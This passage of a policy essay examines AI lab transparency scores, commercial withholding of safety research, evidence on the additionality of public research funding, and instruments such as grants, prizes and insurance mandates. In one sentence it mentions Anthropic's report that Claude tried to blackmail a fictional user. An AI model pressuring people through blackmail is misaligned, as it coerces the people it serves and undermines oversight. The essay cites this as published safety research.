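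The fall in the average score from 58 to 41 overstates the change, because the 2025 index used new indicators and added four companies that all scored in the bottom half: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI. A rough calculation from the published scores and group averages puts the average for the other nine companies at about 49, so the newcomers account for about half of the fall. Companies that write their own reports also tend to score higher. Every company did so in 2024, but in 2025 the researchers had to collect the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral.

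Some companies still seem to have become less open. From 2024 to 2025, Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between 2 and 6 points each, and the new indicators could explain those losses. But OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the research team's summary, notes that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, its main model at the time.

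Most companies report some tests of their models' risks, but few give outsiders enough information to repeat them. No company adequately discloses how much the questions used to test its model overlap with its training data, so readers cannot tell whether a good score reflects ability or memorized answers.

Publishing a model's weights does not fix this. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all released open-weight models and averaged about 30 points. The weights alone do not reveal what data a model was trained on or which risks its developer looked for.

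The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, which may ask more questions before they buy.

### What the labs keep to themselves

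Outsiders cannot tell from publication counts how much research a lab has withheld. Suppose a lab completes 50 safety projects in one year and publishes 30, then completes 120 the next year and publishes 48. Its published output has risen by 60 percent, but the share it publishes has fallen from 60 to 40 percent. A lab could also publish fewer papers because it did less research, without withholding any.

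The evidence on withholding therefore has to come from current or former lab staff. *On closed-door AI safety research*, written by a MATS fellow in 2025, collects some of their accounts. The fellow is confident that the labs keep some safety research internal but much less sure why, and suggests several commercial motives.

A lab may have reasons to hide a safety method that works. It may want to be known as the only safe lab, or to have a head start if regulation tightens. The method may also make models more useful, in which case publishing it would help competitors.

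Labs may also withhold findings that would make them look bad, such as a problem they haven't solved. Another example is a safety technique that works but costs too much to use, since publishing it could lead people to ask why the lab's own models lack it.

Labs probably have the strongest motive to hide methods that improve everyday reliability, which customers already pay for. A secret method for preventing a global catastrophe is a weak selling point unless it also prevents ordinary failures or regulators start to demand it, because a customer's exposure to a catastrophe hardly depends on which lab it buys from. Labs have a motive to hide bad news about both kinds of risk, and this can do more damage than hiding methods. Competitors with the same problem may not know to look for it, whereas a secret method may at least make the lab's own models safer.

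People who have worked at OpenAI give differing accounts of how much of its safety research is published. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that many people there worked on safety and that most of their work was unpublished. Leo Gao, who worked there at the time, said that OpenAI published most of its research relevant to existential risk, though he added that he might be unusually good at ignoring pressure. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met resistance when his research drew attention to such risks. A former policy researcher said that the publication process had slowed over the years and that papers that raised a problem without solving it were especially hard to get through it.

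French-Owen and Gao may both be right. French-Owen was describing safety work in general, most of it on practical matters such as hate speech, self-harm and attempts to hijack a model with hidden instructions. Much of this is engineering that few journals would publish. Gao was talking about a smaller body of research, which people are more likely to intend to publish.

Two Anthropic researchers, one asked in late 2023 and the other more recently, gave similar accounts of how the company publishes safety research. They said staff are generally free to publish it and company policy is to do so even at some commercial cost, but teams weigh the benefit of each paper against the work of writing it up. Both were describing their own employer, and neither gave figures.

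According to *On closed-door AI safety research*, the *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and required researchers to convince several colleagues before publishing. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rivals. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* also reports that safety researchers at DeepMind say they find it harder to get permission to publish.

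The embargo applies to AI research in general, and the account does not show how many safety papers it delayed. Six months is long compared with the roughly four months by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, but the embargo only delays publication. Strauss and colleagues found that DeepMind's published output fell steeply from 2023 to 2024. The fall is consistent with the reports of a stricter policy, but also with DeepMind's change from a research laboratory into the maker of Gemini, which may have left its staff less time to write papers.

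AI companies were secretive before the embargo. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* described leading AI companies asking employees to keep their achievements secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing. Companies had once recruited academics partly by promising that they could continue to publish. This article, too, is about AI advances in general rather than safety research, and a lab that keeps a training method secret may still be willing to publish a paper on interpretability.

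Safety work can go unpublished for many innocent reasons besides the danger of releasing some findings. Writing a good paper takes weeks, and a researcher at a lab may do more good by fixing the next model. *On closed-door AI safety research* says that such reasons probably explain most unpublished safety work. The labs have also published findings that a purely self-interested company might have withheld, such as Anthropic's report that Claude tried to blackmail a fictional user. The accounts of commercial withholding are good evidence that some of it happens, but they come from a handful of people and don't show how much.

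The closest evidence from another industry comes from self-driving cars. In a 2025 study, Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people in that industry about why companies were reluctant to share crash data. Interviewees saw safety knowledge as a private asset that gave their companies an edge, and one called data "the new gold". The motive to withhold safety knowledge may be stronger there than in AI, because passengers care about crashes and companies have to show that their cars are safe before putting them on the road. If governments start to demand similar proof from AI labs, knowing how to provide it will become more valuable, and labs will have more reason to keep that knowledge to themselves unless the rules also require them to share it.

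## Whether public money and open results add anything

Even if AI safety research is underprovided and labs withhold some of what they find, a given public programme may fix neither problem. Whether a particular grant leads to more research is a question of what economists call additionality, the extent to which funding produces research that nobody would otherwise have done.

Suppose a government spends $10 million on 20 safety projects, and 12 of them would have found another funder. The programme has added eight projects, so each added project cost $1.25 million rather than $500,000. Economists call this displacement of private money by public money crowding out. How much it matters depends on where the displaced money goes. A foundation with a fixed budget for AI safety will probably spend the $6 million it saved on other safety projects, so the field loses little. A company might spend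 its savings on chips for its next model. Public money can also crowd in private research, for example by paying for a discovery that makes a company's next project worthwhile.

There seem to be no good estimates of what public funding or open results add to AI safety research, so the best evidence comes from other fields. Comparing funded projects with rejected ones is misleading, because funders try to pick projects that would do well anyway. Economists therefore look for cases where funding arrived partly by chance.

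### Medicine, defence and energy

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid for 28 percent of American medical research in 2008. It scores grant applications and funds them in order until the money runs out, so luck largely decides which applications near the cutoff succeed. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) used that luck in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*. They sorted grants into research areas, each combining a disease with a scientific approach. If six of an area's applications fall near the cutoff, about three should be funded, so if five are funded, the area has a windfall of two grants, or about $3.2 million at the average grant size.

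An extra $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led drug and biotechnology companies to take out 2.7 more patents in related fields, or about one for every two or three grants. About half of the patents resulting from NIH funding concerned a different disease from the one the grant was for. The total included patents that did not cite any NIH-funded work, so it would not have risen if companies had cut back their own research one for one. But Azoulay and colleagues note that companies could have spent less and still patented more, for instance by hiring people who had trained on NIH grants. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about zero to 5.3 patents.

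These results support Nelson's argument that basic research produces benefits in areas nobody predicted, and a funder of AI safety research should probably expect the same. Companies are less likely to build on public research in AI safety than in medicine. Drug companies do so because they can sell the resulting drugs, whereas an AI lab that reads about a better test for biological weapons knowledge gets nothing similar to sell. The benefits were also slow to arrive. Only a fifth of the grants from 1980 to 1985 produced research relevant to a patent within ten years, which is too slow for anyone who expects dangerous AI systems much sooner.

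*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) examines whether public money displaces companies' own research spending. It covers 26 industries in mostly rich OECD countries over 23 years, along with about 12,500 French firms. Governments may favour industries that are struggling or thriving, which would distort a simple comparison, so the study used changes in defence research budgets, which depend more on wars and elections than on how an industry is doing. When a country spends more on defence research, its aerospace industry gets a lot of the money and its textile industry hardly any.

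A 10 percent increase in public research funding for an industry led its companies to increase their own research spending by about 5 percent. At average OECD spending levels, each public dollar led to another $6 of private research spending. For individual French firms, each public euro led to another €0.85 of private spending, though the data are also consistent with no effect.

The $6 figure is easy to misread because the study estimates percentages, so the private money that a public dollar attracts depends on how much companies already spend. The same estimate implies only about 64 cents per public dollar in American aerospace in 2002, when public funding was about four fifths as large as private funding. Private spending on AI is vastly larger than public spending on AI safety, so the formula would give a figure too large to be credible.

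The defence study also counts any extra private research as a success. A public safety programme that led labs to do more research of every kind, including capabilities research, would score well on that measure but might leave the world less safe.

Publicly funded research in one country also led companies in the same industry abroad to do more research, while privately funded research had no effect on research abroad or reduced it. Moretti and colleagues suggest that this may be because governments sometimes require researchers to publish, or because they fund more basic work. If the publishing requirement is part of the reason, some of the benefit of public money comes from openness.

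The energy evidence comes from the US Small Business Innovation Research programme, which awards grants in two stages. *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019) covers more than 4,500 firms that applied to the Energy Department. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition without knowing how many would win. The average competition had 11 applicants and fewer than two winners, so firms just below the cutoff were much like those just above it.

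*Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014) found that a first grant of up to $150,000 raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10 to 19 percent. Grants also left firms with about 19 percent more employees and 15 percent more revenue than they would have had otherwise. The effect on patents, weighted by how often later patents cite them, is less certain. The 2019 report puts it at about 250 percent, while the US National Academies cite an increase of "at least 30 percent" from an earlier version of the research. That version, *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017), found stronger effects for firms that were short of money.

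The second grant, of up to $1 million, had no measurable effect on employment or revenue, and its effect on patents per dollar was much smaller than the first grant's. Howell's summary of her work, NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, partly explains why. Almost 40 percent of the firms that won a first grant never applied for a second, and a disproportionate number of those had raised venture capital. Among larger firms that won many grants, the programme seemed to crowd out private investment.

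This suggests that a public funder of AI safety should favour small first grants to new groups over large repeat grants to established ones. But a nonprofit that tests AI models for free can't replace grants with money from investors and customers, as a successful energy start-up can, so its second grant may matter as much as its first.

### What happened when research became more open

The source of research funding affects what becomes public. The NBER summary also describes a study of researchers at 22 American universities after federal funding in their fields fell. They became about twice as likely to be an inventor on a patent and about half as likely to found a high-tech company. They also published less, especially basic research and papers in leading journals. One reason was that private funders replaced some of the federal money, and their contracts gave the funders more control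 over the results. The government usually claims no property rights in what researchers discover with federal grants.

This may be the most relevant result for AI safety, because it describes what might happen if public funding falls while company funding grows. Counting projects might not reveal the change, since the same professor could still be doing similar work with a different funder's money. The study covers many fields, though, and a company that sponsors an alignment paper may be happy to see it published.

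Openness can also matter when funding stays the same. Around 2000, the public Human Genome Project and a company, Celera, were both sequencing human genes, and the public project made its data free. According to *Heidi Williams* (2011), a post on a legal blog, Celera used contracts to stop customers from passing its data on and required licences for commercial uses. Celera could restrict a gene this way for up to two years, until the public project had sequenced it too. Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, estimated that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 percent.

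Celera restricted its data through contracts, not gene patents. In later work, Bhaven Sampat and Williams compared genes in successful and unsuccessful patent applications and found that patents had little effect on later research. So the type of restriction matters. The terms of service for a proprietary AI model are more like Celera's contracts than like a patent, which at least makes the invention public.

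The public project was going to sequence Celera's genes anyway, so society would have lost little if access had been free. AI differs because no public project is about to build an equivalent of the leading labs' models. A rule that forced labs to open their models might give companies less reason to build them, though some people who worry about AI risk would count that as a benefit. Opening a model can also help attackers, which was hardly a concern with Celera's data.

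*Of Mice and Academics*, a study of laboratory mice by Fiona Murray and colleagues, is closer to the access problem, because researchers need mice, like models, to do their work. DuPont controlled the rights to a technique for switching off genes in chosen tissues and to mice engineered to develop cancer. In the late 1990s, the NIH negotiated agreements that made both easier for academics to use. The study compared research that built on mice covered by the agreements with research that built on other engineered mice, before and after the agreements. Research using the newly accessible mice increased, and much of the increase came from people trying a wider variety of ideas.

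That is a good argument for giving many groups access to AI models, rather than only a few evaluators chosen by a company. The main difference is that a laboratory with a breeding pair can make more mice, while a researcher using an API depends on the company every day. The agreements are also an example of a government using its position as a large funder to negotiate access for a whole field.

### What limits safety research now

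If something other than money limits AI safety research, more public funding may add little. In a May 2026 job advertisement, staff at Coefficient Giving wrote that philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance over the next several years, but had very few people to find and check projects. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, which would otherwise usually go unspent for another year. Coefficient had also begun to identify organisations the field lacked and recruit founders for them, which takes much more staff time per dollar. It closed an open call for proposals to make room for this work.

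One reader was puzzled, because he could name five organisations that could each use another $10 million. A staff member replied that groups can have unmet needs for several reasons:

- The group wants funding from someone other than Coefficient, and such money is scarcer.
- It could use more money well, but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard.
- Its needs have grown since its last grant, and Coefficient cannot keep checking.
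- It is waiting for Coefficient to review it.

How a government can help depends on which of these reasons applies. If groups want a second funder, public money adds something that more money from Coefficient would not. If a project falls below Coefficient's standard, public money will pay for it, but the research may be worth less. If groups are waiting for a review, a government helps mainly by providing staff who can judge applications, as Britain did for the Alignment Project.

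EA Funds, which runs charitable funds for several causes, thinks the shortage is of organisations and founders. It argues that the number of founders depends partly on how risky it is to start an organisation, and that a first grant of $25,000 can determine whether a pilot project happens. This fits Howell's results for small first grants, but EA Funds had an interest in making the argument because it was raising money for a new fund that makes such grants.

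EA Funds also wants to remain open to ideas that no funder has thought of, and some evidence from the US Air Force supports this approach. The Air Force used to run competitions on narrow topics, such as a replacement for silver paint on aircraft. In 2018 it added competitions in which firms could propose anything the Air Force might need. According to the NBER summary, winning an open competition made the military more likely to adopt a firm's technology and the firm more likely to attract investors, while winning a narrow one had no measurable effect. Coefficient's change of approach therefore has a drawback, though recruiting a founder may be the only way to fill a gap that nobody has applied to fill.

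### When extra money goes into pay

A shortage of researchers can also limit what extra money achieves. Suppose 1,000 safety researchers earn $300,000 each, and new grants raise the total available for their pay by 30 percent, from $300 million to $390 million. How much research this adds depends on how many more people enter the field when pay rises.

| Response to a 1% rise in pay (invented example) | Rise in pay | Rise in number of researchers |
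|---|---|---|
| Nobody else enters the field | 30% | 0% |
| 1% more researchers | 14% | 14% |
| 3% more researchers | 7% | 22% |

In the middle case, the extra $90 million pays for 140 more researchers, or about $640,000 each, even though each earns only $342,000. The difference goes to people already in the field. Labs and universities that received none of the money also have to raise salaries to keep their staff, so they may hire fewer researchers.

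Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that government research spending in the United States raised scientists' pay, particularly in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that the usual estimates of what such spending achieves could be 30 to 50 percent too high.

Later evidence is mixed. In France, Moretti and colleagues found that public research funding was associated with much larger increases in the number of researchers than in their pay, but estimates from their more reliable method were too imprecise to confirm this or rule it out. Among the energy firms Howell studied, a first grant increased the number of employees and raised average pay by about 11 percent. Part of that raise may have been deferred pay, because firms short of cash seem to pay staff less at first and make it up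 to them later.

AI companies can pay researchers much more than governments or foundations can. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, cite reports that Meta offered one researcher $250 million over four years. They also cite a model based on nearly seven million papers, in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the next year than average researchers with ten years' experience. This comparison is between two very different groups, so it shows more about who is leaving universities than about how many are leaving.

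A researcher who joins a lab may still work on safety, and may do it better with access to the lab's models. But she can no longer criticise the lab as an outsider, and the lab can decide whether to publish her work. The freedom to publish helps universities recruit. Schneier and Sanders report that industry research jobs that allow publication attract people for about 20 percent less than similar jobs that forbid it. But a researcher who would accept $400,000 instead of $500,000 in order to publish is still asking for more than most universities can pay.

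To learn whether new safety funding produces more research or only raises pay, funders would need to know how many researchers each grant supports, what they earn and where they worked before. Previous jobs matter because hiring from another safety group adds little to the total number of safety researchers, while hiring from physics or a lab's capabilities team increases it. Hiring from a capabilities team also leaves fewer people doing that work. This kind of tracking is possible, since the study of federal funding cuts linked university payrolls to tax records, publications and patents.

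The Alignment Project could supply more direct evidence than anyone seems to have now, though from a small sample. A follow-up could compare the 41 shortlisted applications that weren't funded with the funded projects that reviewers rated about the same, as Howell did with energy firms. If most of the 41 went ahead with other money, the Alignment Project added less research than its budget suggests.

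### What governments can do that donors may not

Government funding can outlast one donor's interest. The Long-Term Future Fund, which has made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million since 2017, is closing in 2026. EA Funds is replacing it with a new fund that starts with about $1 million. The collapse of FTX ended another source of money much more suddenly.

Public money also depends less on the success of AI companies. EA Funds cites an estimate that AI fortunes could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give. Governments have their own interests, including tax revenue and a strong AI industry, but their grant budgets do not fall when a lab's share price does.

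A government can also make access compulsory, whereas a foundation can only ask a lab for its training records or pay someone else to ask. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and can fine a company that refuses. The American and British institutes still rely mostly on voluntary agreements. If lack of access is what holds researchers back, this power may help more than a large grant programme.

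The usual objection to public funding is that governments are slow and change their priorities. Howell heard that applying for a small energy grant could take one or two employees two months of full-time work, while Coefficient approved its first grant to Tsimerman's institute in 12 days. Governments can also be less steady than a committed donor. The United States doubled the NIH's budget in the five years to 2003, then kept it roughly flat. In March 2026, Schneier and Sanders wrote that American universities were suffering "massive losses of federal funding". The White House wants to cut the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half in 2027. Britain promised a second round of the Alignment Project, but it has not appeared.

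Unstable funding is a serious objection to relying on public grants, because a research group that loses its funding for two years may not survive to receive the next grant. The objection applies less to laws that give inspectors compulsory access to models, which also need staff and money but don't expire at the end of each budget year. Governments can also protect a programme by fixing its share of spending, although its funding will still fall if the overall budget does. Congress set up the small-business scheme in 1982, and by 2017 it required 11 agencies to spend 3.2 percent of their outside research budgets on it.

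### Which instrument fixes which problem

| Instrument | Problem it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | Companies have little reason to pay for the research | May displace other funding or raise pay |
| Prizes | The same, when a funder can define success but doesn't know who will achieve it | Researchers need money before they win |
| Public laboratories | Too few independent people can test models and handle dangerous findings | Have to compete with labs for staff, and may lack access to models |
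| Publication conditions on grants | Researchers or their employers keep results private | Cover only research the funder pays for |
| Compulsory joint insurance | Labs free-ride on one another and ignore harm to outsiders | The insurer has to judge risks that have no track record |

Grants and prizes both increase the reward for doing research, but they suit different problems. A prize works well for a problem like reducing sycophancy in a small model, because a funder can write the test in advance and pay whoever passes it. Prizes suit exploratory research poorly, since nobody can specify its results beforehand. A prize also leaves the risk of failure with the researcher, which Arrow considered one of the reasons for underinvestment in research.

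A public laboratory can do research that shouldn't be published, such as testing what information a model can give about biological weapons. It can also build things that companies have no reason to build. Schneier and Sanders give the example of Apertus, a language model built by Swiss public institutions, which are open about its training data and development as well as its weights. Researchers can use it to study how a behaviour arises during training, which is hard with a model whose data are secret. But Apertus was not designed to match the leading models, so researchers cannot use it to find out what those models do.

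It costs a funder little to require grant holders to publish their results and code, with exceptions for dangerous findings decided by someone other than the researcher's employer. These conditions would not affect research that a lab pays for itself, which may be most AI safety research.

The insurance mandate proposed in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* would put the cost of safety research on companies instead of taxpayers. Governments would require the leading AI developers to insure against catastrophic accidents, preferably through one mutual insurer that they would own together. The insurer would pay for the damage an accident caused, so it would have a reason to fund research that made accidents less likely. Because it would cover all the leading developers, it would benefit whichever of them used the results. Developers could not meet the requirement with a "captive", an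 insurer owned by the company it insures, because each captive would benefit only when its own developer used the research.

In the five-lab example, a mutual that had to pay for all the harm to outsiders would spend the full $2,000 million. If its cover stopped at half of the harm, it would count 200 for its members' benefits and 900 for the harm, and spend

200 + 900 = 1,100,

still in millions of dollars. This is far more than the $40 million the labs would spend alone, but the mandate's value clearly depends on how much cover it requires. An insurer, like a lab, cannot pay out more than it has.

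Insurance could also make accidents more likely, because a company that will not bear the full cost of an accident has less reason to avoid one. Economists call this moral hazard. The article therefore relies on the insurer to charge riskier labs more, make each lab pay part of any loss, and inspect what the labs do. Insurers in other industries have sometimes failed at this by setting prices too low to win customers or accepting paperwork as proof of safety. A single insurer would not need to compete on price, but the companies it was supposed to discipline would own it. It would also have to price accidents that have never happened, whereas insurers had some history to work from in the cases the article examines, which are nuclear accidents, terrorism, pandemics and cyberattacks.

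A mutual would also have little reason to publish its research, because sharing it among members would be enough to reduce the mutual's own losses. Universities, regulators and developers outside the mutual could therefore be left without the results. A government that wanted the research public would have to make publication a condition of the mandate.
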